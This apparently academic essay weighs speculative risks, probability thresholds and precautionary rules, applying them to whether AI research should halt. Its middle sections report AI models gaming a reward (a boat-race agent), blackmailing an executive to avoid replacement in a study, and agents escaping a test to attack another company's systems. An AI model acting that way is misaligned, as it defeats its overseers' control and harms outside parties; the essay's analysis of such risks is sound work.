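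In 1954, American scientists tested a nuclear device called Castle Bravo, expecting a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use the test to show that experts in a hard science can get a model badly wrong even when they know the stakes are high. Scientists corrected the model afterwards. If an error led to human extinction, the proof would come with the catastrophe itself, and nobody would be left to correct the model.

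### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The simplest way to filter out speculative harms is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends this by arguing that people who always maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death. Most of us already do something similar. Few drivers, for example, weigh the chance of a fatal crash before a five-minute trip to the shops.

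In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000 as the threshold for ignoring a risk. That may be reasonable for a risk to one person, but ignoring a risk of that size to all 8 billion people means ignoring 800,000 expected deaths. Small risks also accumulate. If 1,000 experiments each carry a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, their combined risk is about 9.5%, but a regulator who applied this threshold to each one separately would allow them all.

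A threshold also gives different answers when people describe the same risk differently, a problem that Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers unavoidable. Suppose the threshold is one in 1,000 and the chance of an AI disaster is one in 500. The disaster counts if we treat it as a single risk. But if we split it into ten equally likely scenarios, such as an engineered plague or an attack on power grids, each has a probability of one in 5,000 and is ignored. Cibinel (2023) adds that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either back to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

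Another way to stop the mugger is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. Kosonen notes that a very high cap still permits verdicts that look fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has a limit, since another year of misery seems to matter just as much, however many came before it.

In *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities offers a better reason to discard tiny probabilities. It argues that rounding them down to zero is sometimes justified because our evidence is often too coarse to determine them. If we cannot tell whether a probability is 10⁻¹² or 10⁻²⁰, a calculation that depends on the difference is worthless. This answers the mugger, whose whole case rests on a figure that Pascal made up on the spot, but it doesn't justify dismissing AI risk, because the probabilities that researchers give for an AI disaster are, as *Big Bang,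 Low Bar* remarks, very far from tiny. If those estimates deserve any trust, the risk of an AI catastrophe is above any sensible threshold.

### Requiring a mechanism and independent evidence

We can ask how a speculative harm would come about, rather than how small its probability is. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can prove it is safe to drop a pencil. They answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. The mugger's offer also fails this test, since only his word connects the wallet with extra days of life.

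Some harms that sound strange still have a plausible mechanism. Before physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States switched on a particle accelerator called the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), critics feared that it might create *strangelets*, small clumps of a hypothetical form of matter called strange matter. If strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, and if a strangelet has a negative charge and interacts readily enough, it could attract atomic nuclei and convert the whole Earth into strange matter. These conditions come from published physics, and scientists can investigate each of them. A plausible mechanism is therefore reason to investigate a harm, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

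The test can miss real harms and let in unlikely ones. It would not have required the Castle Bravo scientists to worry about lithium-7, because their model left out the reaction. It can also let in an unlikely harm if someone describes a long chain of events well enough to make it sound likely. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of happening, given the ones before, the whole chain has only a 3% chance. At 90% per step, the chance is 59%.

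Independent evidence helps with both problems. A mistake in one line of argument will probably not recur in another that starts from different data. If two independent safety arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The same reasoning applies to arguments for danger. A harm becomes more credible when theory, experiments and incidents outside the laboratory all point to it, though ten essays that repeat the same theory count as only one line of evidence.

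### When the safety argument may be wrong

So far the question has been when to believe a warning. Ord and colleagues ask when to believe a reassurance. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What it really gives is the probability *if its argument is sound*. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. The probability we want is then

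P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

P(X|A) is the report's own figure, and P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that a solid-looking argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even then the chance of catastrophe is only one in 1,000. This gives

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

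The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly.

When a reported risk is close to zero, allowing for a flaw in the analysis will nearly always raise the estimate, because the true risk can hardly be any lower. For a moderate risk, the correction barely matters and might change 10% to 10.001%. Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

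The physicists who assessed RHIC put the strangelet risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, more than a million times the risk it reported. The argument did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and the stars through countless natural collisions of the same kind, but Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that survived, even if most planets do not. By then RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody knew that when RHIC started.

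Critics of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN worried mainly that it might create black holes. The main safety analysis, by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, used three arguments. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would vanish at once. If they did not vanish, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped and survived charged black holes produced by cosmic rays. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument applies if the one before it fails, so Ord and colleagues think the combination is much stronger than any single argument.

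They still did not think it was enough. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. If society would tolerate an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives, the probability of disaster had to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance that the safety case was flawed was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had offered an argument for a number that low.

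Physicists sometimes claim more confidence than any human argument can support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. But allowing for flaws in a safety case does not always favour a halt. If the case had a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, and a flawed case meant a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the total risk would be 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.65 expected deaths. The decision therefore depends on the probability of disaster given a flaw, which is the number physicists know least about. The Earth's survival after CERN went ahead is weak evidence that the risk was tiny, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even a one-in-1,000 risk.

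### The feared mechanism and the estimates for AI

For AI, the feared mechanism is fairly specific. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) outline the usual argument in *What Is AI Safety?*. As AI systems become more capable, they will get better at pursuing long-term goals without human supervision. Their goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, partly because more resources help with almost any goal, and partly because training can produce a goal the developers didn't intend. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported a small example in 2016. They rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

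Several groups have tried to estimate the probability of the outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some were asked to estimate the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and others the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it.

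The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. Participants spent months debating questions including how likely AI was to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

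In 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at 10%, according to the international-relations scholar Yossi Mekelberg.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | Open | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers | The same, from inability to control AI | Open | 10% (median) |
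| AI experts in the tournament | Fewer than 5,000 survivors, because of AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 survivors, because of AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | About 10 years | 10% |

These figures measure different things. A world in which AIs rule over billions of surviving humans would count in the survey but not in the tournament. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but that phrase could cover a wide range of outcomes.

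The survey's estimates may also be unreliable. The median probability given for a catastrophe from losing control of AI was twice the median for a catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, although the first is included in the second and so cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many had no settled estimate and reacted to the wording. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and knowing how to build AI doesn't necessarily make them good at forecasting its effects on civilisation.

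### Whether anyone should use these numbers

*AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, and no theory that predicts it as the laws of motion predict an asteroid's path. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork expressed in numbers.

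A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the risk of rare disasters, because forecasters earn their records on events that happen fairly often. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 rare disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.01% chance, and none of them happens. Standard scoring rules will give the two forecasters nearly the same score, although one's estimates were 100 times as high as the other's.

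*Big Bang, Low Bar* had already given the best reply to this objection, which is that risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities from expert judgement, and have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. A government that lets AI research continue because nobody knows the risk has still acted as if the risk were acceptable.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these estimates are too imprecise for a cost-benefit calculation. The medians run from 0.38% to 10%, a factor of 26, and averaging them won't fix that. But someone can distrust all of these estimates as measurements and still accept that the risk isn't negligible. Even the superforecasters' median is 38 times Buffon's threshold, and superforecasters have tended to underestimate AI. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical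 Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. That is a reason not to treat the lower estimate of extinction risk as the safe one, though it doesn't show that either group is right about extinction.

Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they far exceed human intelligence. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such growth would be extraordinary and that the evidence for it is thin. Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances. The chip industry, for example, has needed many times more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Growth may also stall if one input, such as the supply of electricity, can't keep pace with the rest.

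One answer to Thorstad's argument is that AI could supply the extra researchers itself. Companies already report that their models help to build better successors, according to the magazine Down To Earth. But these are the companies' own claims, and a model can do much useful work without causing runaway growth. A stronger answer is that the danger may not depend on runaway growth, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* mentions that less powerful AI might also pose existential risks. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover in the next few years, but a weaker reason to doubt a gradual loss of control.

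In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad also questions the size of the loss. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive only about four more, and eliminating this century's risk would add just one. People who believe that the risk is high and permanent therefore cannot also claim that 10³⁸ lives per century depend on reducing it now. They can reply that the risk will fall once humanity has learned to control AI. That may be true, but it is another prediction and needs its own evidence.

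The correction for flawed arguments applies to both sides here. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the risk at 0.01%, thinks it 90% likely to be sound, and would otherwise accept 5%. The combined estimate is

(0.0001 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.5%,

or 50 times the sceptic's own figure. Now take a pessimist whose argument makes catastrophe 95% certain, but who admits a 50% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 2%. The pessimist's estimate falls to 48.5%. Extreme confidence in either direction requires an argument that is almost certainly free of mistakes, and nobody has one about a machine that does not exist yet.

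### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most of the evidence for the mechanism came from theory and toy examples like the boat race, but there is now better evidence for its early steps. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 leading models as email assistants in fictional companies. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, without being told to. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the results show what such models can do under pressure, but not how often they would do it in normal use.

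One of the real incidents of 2026 occurred in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. As in the boat race, they pursued a narrow objective by means that their developers had not authorised, but on a much larger scale and with consequences for an outside company.

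There is direct evidence that AI agents can exceed their authorised scope, cooperate in doing so and get past some of the barriers meant to contain them. The rest of the mechanism is extrapolation. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, or an AI that keeps a hostile goal for months across different tasks, permanently prevents its developers from shutting it down, or gains lasting control over money, weapons or governments. People discovered the July attack and contained the agents within days, but it is an open question whether they could do the same with much more capable systems.

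How far the incidents should raise an estimate of catastrophe depends on how much more likely they were if the danger is real than if it is not. Someone who started at 5% and thinks such incidents are twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not should move to about 9.5%. Someone who expected incidents like these in either case should hardly change their estimate, because clumsy agents and poorly secured tests could produce them without any deeper threat. An incident can also lower the risk if it frightens developers into improving security. The change in evidence matters more than the exact number, because a warning that once rested on theory alone now has experiments and a real intrusion to support its first steps.

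### The same standard for the benefits

Down To Earth lists the belief that the benefits outweigh the risks among the main reasons AI companies keep developing AI despite their own warnings. Many of those benefits are speculative in the same way as the harms. Nobody has seen AI cure most major diseases, no theory gives the probability that it will, and Amodei's forecast of such cures is as much a personal judgement as Hubinger's 10% estimate. Anyone who dismisses Hubinger's estimate as guesswork has to dismiss Amodei's forecast too, or explain how they differ.

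The predictions that AI could end disease and that it could end humanity both have a plausible mechanism. AI can already help design molecules, and better molecules can become better drugs. Agents that exceed their scope could become agents that nobody can stop. But the evidence for each prediction, such as rentosertib's small trial or the Hugging Face attack, covers only the early steps and not the important later ones. The gap between the evidence and the predicted outcome is about as large in both cases.

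The correction for flawed arguments also applies to predicted benefits. Suppose the case for rapid cures implies an 80% chance that AI will avert half of all deaths, but the case has only a 50% chance of being sound, and the chance of averting those deaths is 10% if it is unsound. The overall chance of success falls to 45%, and the optimistic estimate of 24.8 million lives lost per year of delay falls to about 14 million, which is still enormous. Supporters of a halt are no more justified in dismissing this benefit as hype than their opponents are in dismissing extinction as science fiction.

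The predicted benefits are easier to test because people can try them a little at a time. If an AI-designed drug fails, its developers lose money and some patients may suffer, but the next trial can build on what went wrong. Researchers can therefore keep gathering evidence about cures until they know whether the cures work, but they can gather evidence only about the early steps toward extinction. Equal treatment means asking the same questions of both predictions and giving neither credit for evidence it lacks, rather than waiting until both are equally well proven.

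## Applying a precautionary rule

There is evidence for only the early steps of the feared mechanism, and median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 26. A precautionary rule suits this kind of case because people can apply it without agreeing on a probability. Whether it supports a halt depends on its wording, and the OECD notes that scholars have identified at least 19 definitions of the precautionary principle.

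### The three parts of the rule

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that all versions of the precautionary principle share the same three-part structure, as Turner and Hartzell explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). A *harm condition* sets how bad the possible effect of an activity must be. A *knowledge condition* sets how much evidence must connect the activity with that effect. The *remedy* is the action to take when both conditions hold.

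The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats all three parts as adjustable. Three versions that he discusses show how much the adjustments matter:

| Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | The harm is possible | Ban the activity |
| Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism exists | Phase out or significantly restrict the activity |
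| Irreversible harm | There is some scientific evidence for it | Use an alternative, if feasible |

The rule in the top row would ban almost all research, since hardly any irreversible harm is strictly impossible. The middle rule would restrict frontier AI but leave most other science alone. Under the bottom rule, AI research could continue wherever no alternative would do the same job. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is weaker than all of these. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies with it, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason.

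Manson criticised a version he called the *catastrophe principle*, which requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. But God might instead punish people who believe only to be safe. Similarly, AI might destroy humanity, but it might also be the only way to stop some future plague, so the catastrophe principle both requires and forbids halting AI research.

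A stricter knowledge condition avoids this problem, but Turner and Hartzell warn that it can be too strict. A precautionary rule that requires strong evidence no longer works in the uncertain cases it is meant for. If regulators had to watch an AI evade its developers' control for months before they could act, they might act too late.

The remedy need not be a ban. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of remedy: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage while the activity continues, and repairing the damage afterwards. For AI, these could mean not training a model, testing and isolating it, restricting what it can control, and requiring its developer to pay for any harm. Repair is useless against extinction, and it is hard to know which of the other three would work. Choosing an effective remedy takes some understanding of how the harm comes about,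 which people lack when they invoke precaution.

### When to plan for the worst case

One way to turn precaution into an exact rule is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option yields either 7 or 6 units of value and another yields either 15 or 5. Under maximin, the first option is better because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if each option has a 99% chance of its better outcome, the expected values are 6.99 and 14.9, so following maximin means giving up more than half the expected value to improve the worst outcome by one unit.

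The economist John Harsanyi raised this kind of objection in 1975 against the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to choose principles of justice. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she would have to take the dull job however safe flying is, and by the same reasoning she could hardly cross a street.

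Rawls had recommended maximin only in special circumstances, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary rule on them in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He would apply maximin only when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
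3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Harsanyi's New Yorker meets neither of the first two conditions. She can look up the risk of a crash, and she cares a great deal about the better job. Gardiner's rule therefore doesn't require her to stay at home.

Climate change fits the conditions better. As Gardiner (2004) argued, some of its possible effects are catastrophic and nobody knows the probability of an abrupt change. The estimated cost of stabilising emissions is only about 2% of world production, so people would give up little by acting.

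Harsanyi did not accept that unknown probabilities justify maximin. He thought people should use their best estimates, and treat outcomes as equally likely if they have no information at all. But equal probabilities are a poor basis for a decision about extinction, because they depend on how people describe the outcomes. If the possible outcomes of AI are extinction and survival, the chance of extinction is 50%. If we divide survival into nine different futures, the chance of extinction falls to 10%.

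Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, almost any sensible rule recommends it. The choice is harder when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or may not work, and Gardiner's rule does not show what to do as his conditions weaken. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests extending the idea by basing precaution on an aversion to risk instead of a dislike of unknown probabilities. Someone could then give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones, even when the probabilities are known.

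Another rule for cases without probabilities, *minimax regret*, takes account of the benefits lost through caution. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a halt scores 0, a catastrophe −100, and successful AI +60. Continuing the research could then cause a regret of 100 and halting it a regret of 60, so the rule favors a halt. If success scored +150, halting could cause a regret of 150 and the rule would favor research. Maximin favors a halt in both cases because it depends only on the worst result of each option, not on how good success would be.

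### Repeated risks and ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strong rule for a narrow class of dangers. They call an outcome *ruin* if a system can never recover from it, as when a gambler loses his last coin or a species dies out. If an action might cause severe harm to the whole public, they would forbid it until science is nearly certain that it is safe.

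Their main argument concerns repetition. If each action carries a probability *p* of ruin, the probability of ruin after *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each action carries a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 63% after 10,000 actions and 99.3% after 50,000. Anyone who accepts one such risk as reasonable has the same reason to accept the next, so Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

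Repeating a risk of ruin indefinitely makes ruin almost certain if the risk stays the same, but not if it falls quickly enough. If the first risk is one in 10,000 and each later risk is half the one before, the total never exceeds one in 5,000. AI companies keep training more capable models, but nobody knows whether the risk rises or falls from one model to the next. The same reasoning can also support AI research. A world without advanced AI still faces risks of nuclear war and pandemics every year, and those accumulate too. If AI made them much smaller, giving it up could make eventual ruin more likely.

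Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad. They measure harm by both the size and the duration of the destruction, and extinction lasts forever. Any probability of an infinite loss then outweighs every finite benefit. But if continuing AI research and halting it both leave some chance of extinction, both have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation cannot rank them even if extinction is a thousand times as likely under one of them. The loss is also probably finite, since the stars that could support life will eventually burn out. We can still give special priority to preventing extinction, but we would have to compare how likely it is under each option.

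Taleb and colleagues apply the rule only to harms that can spread through a whole system. This restriction is more useful than the infinite loss because experts can often tell whether a harm could spread worldwide even when they cannot estimate its probability. Taleb and colleagues therefore want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which could spread across the globe, but not on nuclear energy, whose damage they consider comparatively contained and better understood. For localized harms, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

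This distinction would separate some kinds of AI from others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Such a tool is dangerous, but a chemical attack usually harms people in one place, so ordinary safety rules might be enough. An AI that helped to design a contagious virus, or that could copy itself across the world's computers, would pose the kind of danger for which Taleb and colleagues reserve their strictest rule.

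### Whether precaution forbids the halt as well

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, argues that the strongest versions of the precautionary principle are incoherent. Every option carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between" (quoted in *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*). AI research might lead to a catastrophe, but a halt might leave millions of people to die of diseases that AI could have cured, or might let a less careful country take the lead in secret. A strict rule against possible serious harm would therefore forbid both.

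Ignoring far-fetched harms does not help much, because some of the harms a halt could cause are realistic. Saying that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it is not enough either, because, as Steel points out, a government that bans something is acting and is therefore responsible for the harm its ban causes.

Steel argues that a precaution must be proportionate to the threat, which he divides into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. He applies both to a carbon tax. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective tax would reduce world output in 2050 by an estimated 1% to 3.5%, according to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame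 Philosophical Reviews. Steel considers the harm from climate change a catastrophe but not the lost output, so the rule that supports the tax does not also forbid it.

Whether a halt on AI is consistent with the rule depends on the rule's harm condition. A six-month pause easily passes a rule that restricts any activity with a plausible mechanism for causing human extinction, because it's hard to see how a short delay could wipe out humanity. But if the rule restricts anything that could lead to 10 million deaths, it would forbid a long halt as well as the research, since by the optimistic estimate each year of delay leads to 24.8 million deaths. A permanent halt might also fail a rule against existential catastrophes, since it could itself be one.

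Efficiency also counts against a halt if measures with fewer drawbacks, such as testing and containment, would lower the risk as much. Steel's rule would then require those measures instead. Supporters of a halt therefore have to argue that milder measures would not work as well. Steel also insists that uncertainty must not justify endless delay, so opponents of a halt cannot demand years of research into which measure has the fewest drawbacks before accepting any.

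The reviewer doubts that Steel's rule is fair. Steel wants scientists to take more care not to miss dangers, and regulators to apply a precautionary rule to their findings. The reviewer objects that this would count the same possible harm two or three times. The reviewer also complains that Steel never defines a catastrophe, without which nobody can compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This matters for AI because both sides can call what they fear a catastrophe. The consistency test works only if people agree on the harm condition before they know which policy it will favor.

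### Peterson's impossibility proof

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, raises the more formal objection that no version of the principle can guide choices that may lead to fatal outcomes, because each conflicts with other things we expect of rational decisions. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the main proof and disputes it.

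Peterson starts from a precautionary rule that he thinks every supporter of precaution should accept. If two acts carry non-negligible risks of equally bad fatal outcomes, and one risk is sufficiently higher, we should prefer the other act. He adds that if an act becomes less likely to bring a very good result and more likely to bring a merely decent one, some reduction in its risk of death would exactly make up for the loss. He also assumes that we can rank all acts consistently, and that we never prefer an act to one whose results are at least as good whatever happens.

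Roughly, the conflict arises because the trade-off condition allows two acts to be equally good even though one is more likely to be fatal. Suppose one medicine has a 5% risk of death and excellent results otherwise, and another has a 3% risk and somewhat poorer results. If the difference in results exactly balances the difference in risk, we should be indifferent between them. But if a difference of two percentage points is enough to trigger the precautionary rule, the rule contradicts this by telling us to prefer the safer medicine.

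Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but rejects his assumptions. Many supporters of precaution think that no ordinary benefit can make up for a fatal outcome, so they have no reason to accept the trade-off condition, which Peterson introduced for this proof. The proof also requires a known list of possible outcomes, but precaution may matter most when the list is incomplete, as when nobody foresaw that the chemicals in refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Peterson's version of the rule also compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. It could therefore favor an act with ten separate 2% chances of disaster over an act with a single 5% chance, even though the first act has a higher total risk of disaster.

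Peterson replied to Boyer-Kassem's objections in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem defended them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). The dispute shows what a supporter of strict precaution has to give up. Supporters who refuse every trade-off between fatal risks and benefits escape Peterson's proof, but then have to explain why people may drive to work. If they allow such trade-offs for small risks, they need a reason to forbid them for large ones. A plausible reason is that a society can recover from car crashes but not from extinction.

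Peterson would keep precaution as a rule about what to believe, according to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*. Decision-makers would listen to all experts and prefer false alarms to missed dangers. Toxicologists do something similar when they set a reference dose for people, usually by dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100. An AI regulator could likewise assume that a model is more capable than its tests suggest. The rule would affect how regulators judge the evidence, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

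### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More proposed the *proactionary principle* as a rival to precaution. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable, so anyone who wants to restrict a technology must justify doing so. They must judge the risks by the available science instead of public fears, count the opportunities lost to the restriction, and choose measures that fit the probability and size of the harm. Part of More's reasoning is that few people understood the most important inventions when they first appeared.

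More and Steel both want measures in proportion to the threat and consider the downsides of a restriction. They differ mainly on what should happen when evidence is missing. More's rule lets the research continue because its opponents haven't made their case, while under Steel's a serious and plausible threat can be enough to restrict it.

More's default is sensible when people can learn from their mistakes, as they can with a bad drug but not with extinction. His rule also ties restrictions to the probability of harm, which nobody can measure for superintelligence. Developers would therefore be free to continue until the risk became measurable, and by then it might be too late to stop.

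The burden of proof affects how much people learn about a technology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that developers have a reason to investigate a product if they must show it is safe, but may prefer not to know if it is presumed safe until proven otherwise. It also describes a compromise in which critics would provide some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and developers would have to disclose information about the technology before proceeding. This compromise suits AI because companies know far more about their models than outsiders do.

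### Gardiner's conditions applied to advanced AI

Gardiner's first condition, that nobody has reliable probabilities, seems to hold. The median estimates are far apart, and nobody can show which is nearest the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such estimates also weakens the expected-value case for continuing and makes Gardiner's rule easier to apply. Someone who thinks the range is still informative could reject the condition, but would then have to defend their own estimate.

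The second condition requires people to care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and people disagree about this condition most. Bostrom argues that the status quo is fatal to everyone alive, because they will all die without a cure for ageing. He compares them to a heart patient considering an operation. At worst, the patient dies on the operating table instead of dying of heart disease some time later. Under maximin, the patient should refuse the operation because dying later is slightly better, but most people would want to know how many healthy years a successful operation could give them. If AI could give people centuries of life, they have a great deal to gain and the second condition fails.

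Defenders of a halt reply that the minimum at stake is the survival of humanity. Individuals would still die, but their children and grandchildren would live on. Billions of people already find such a life worth living, so the minimum seems acceptable. On this view, longer lives would be welcome but could not make up for the end of the species. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred similarly interprets Gardiner's second condition as holding when some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain could outweigh them.

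Each reply depends on whose loss counts. A person-affecting utilitarian will side with Bostrom if superintelligence is likely to extend the lives of people alive today. Someone who cares about future generations has more reason to protect the minimum, but on the total view the gains from advanced technology are also enormous. Gardiner's second condition therefore fits people who value the continuation of humanity but are fairly content with life as it is. They might reasonably support a long halt, but they cannot assume that a 70-year-old with cancer, who has far more to gain from a quick cure, will agree.

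A six-month pause gives up far fewer benefits than a permanent ban, so it meets the second condition more easily. But it also guarantees less, because the danger returns when research resumes unless people have used the time to reduce it. Even a permanent ban cannot guarantee humanity's survival, since a state might break it in secret and other disasters could still happen. No policy on AI therefore offers the secure minimum that Gardiner's rule assumes the cautious option has.

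The third condition, an unacceptable worst case, is the easiest to satisfy because almost everyone regards human extinction as unacceptable. Even Barnett, who thinks an AI civilisation might be as valuable as a human one, does not welcome the deaths of everyone alive.

The fourth condition is that a disaster must be realistic, though it need not be probable. Hopster notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement" because it rules out fanciful disasters. The loss of control over AI has a plausible mechanism, and the incidents of 2026 support its early steps. The later steps remain speculative, but the condition does not require proof of them. Hendrycks and colleagues add three other routes to catastrophe: people could misuse AI deliberately, competition could push companies and armies to deploy it unsafely, and organisations could have accidents. Some of these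 routes do not require a superintelligence, so doubts about runaway self-improvement do not make every AI catastrophe unrealistic.

Three of the conditions in Gardiner's rule plausibly hold for advanced AI. Under the rule, the case for a halt then depends on whether people would accept life without superintelligence as a good enough minimum.

### A numerical limit on the risk

A rule can also set a maximum acceptable risk instead of requiring a comparison of worst cases. Suppose governments allowed AI to proceed only if its existential risk stayed below 0.001% per century, or one in 100,000. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk that AI causes a near-extinction by 2100 is 380 times that limit, and the experts' is 3,000 times. If either estimate is even roughly right, governments would have to halt AI under this rule.

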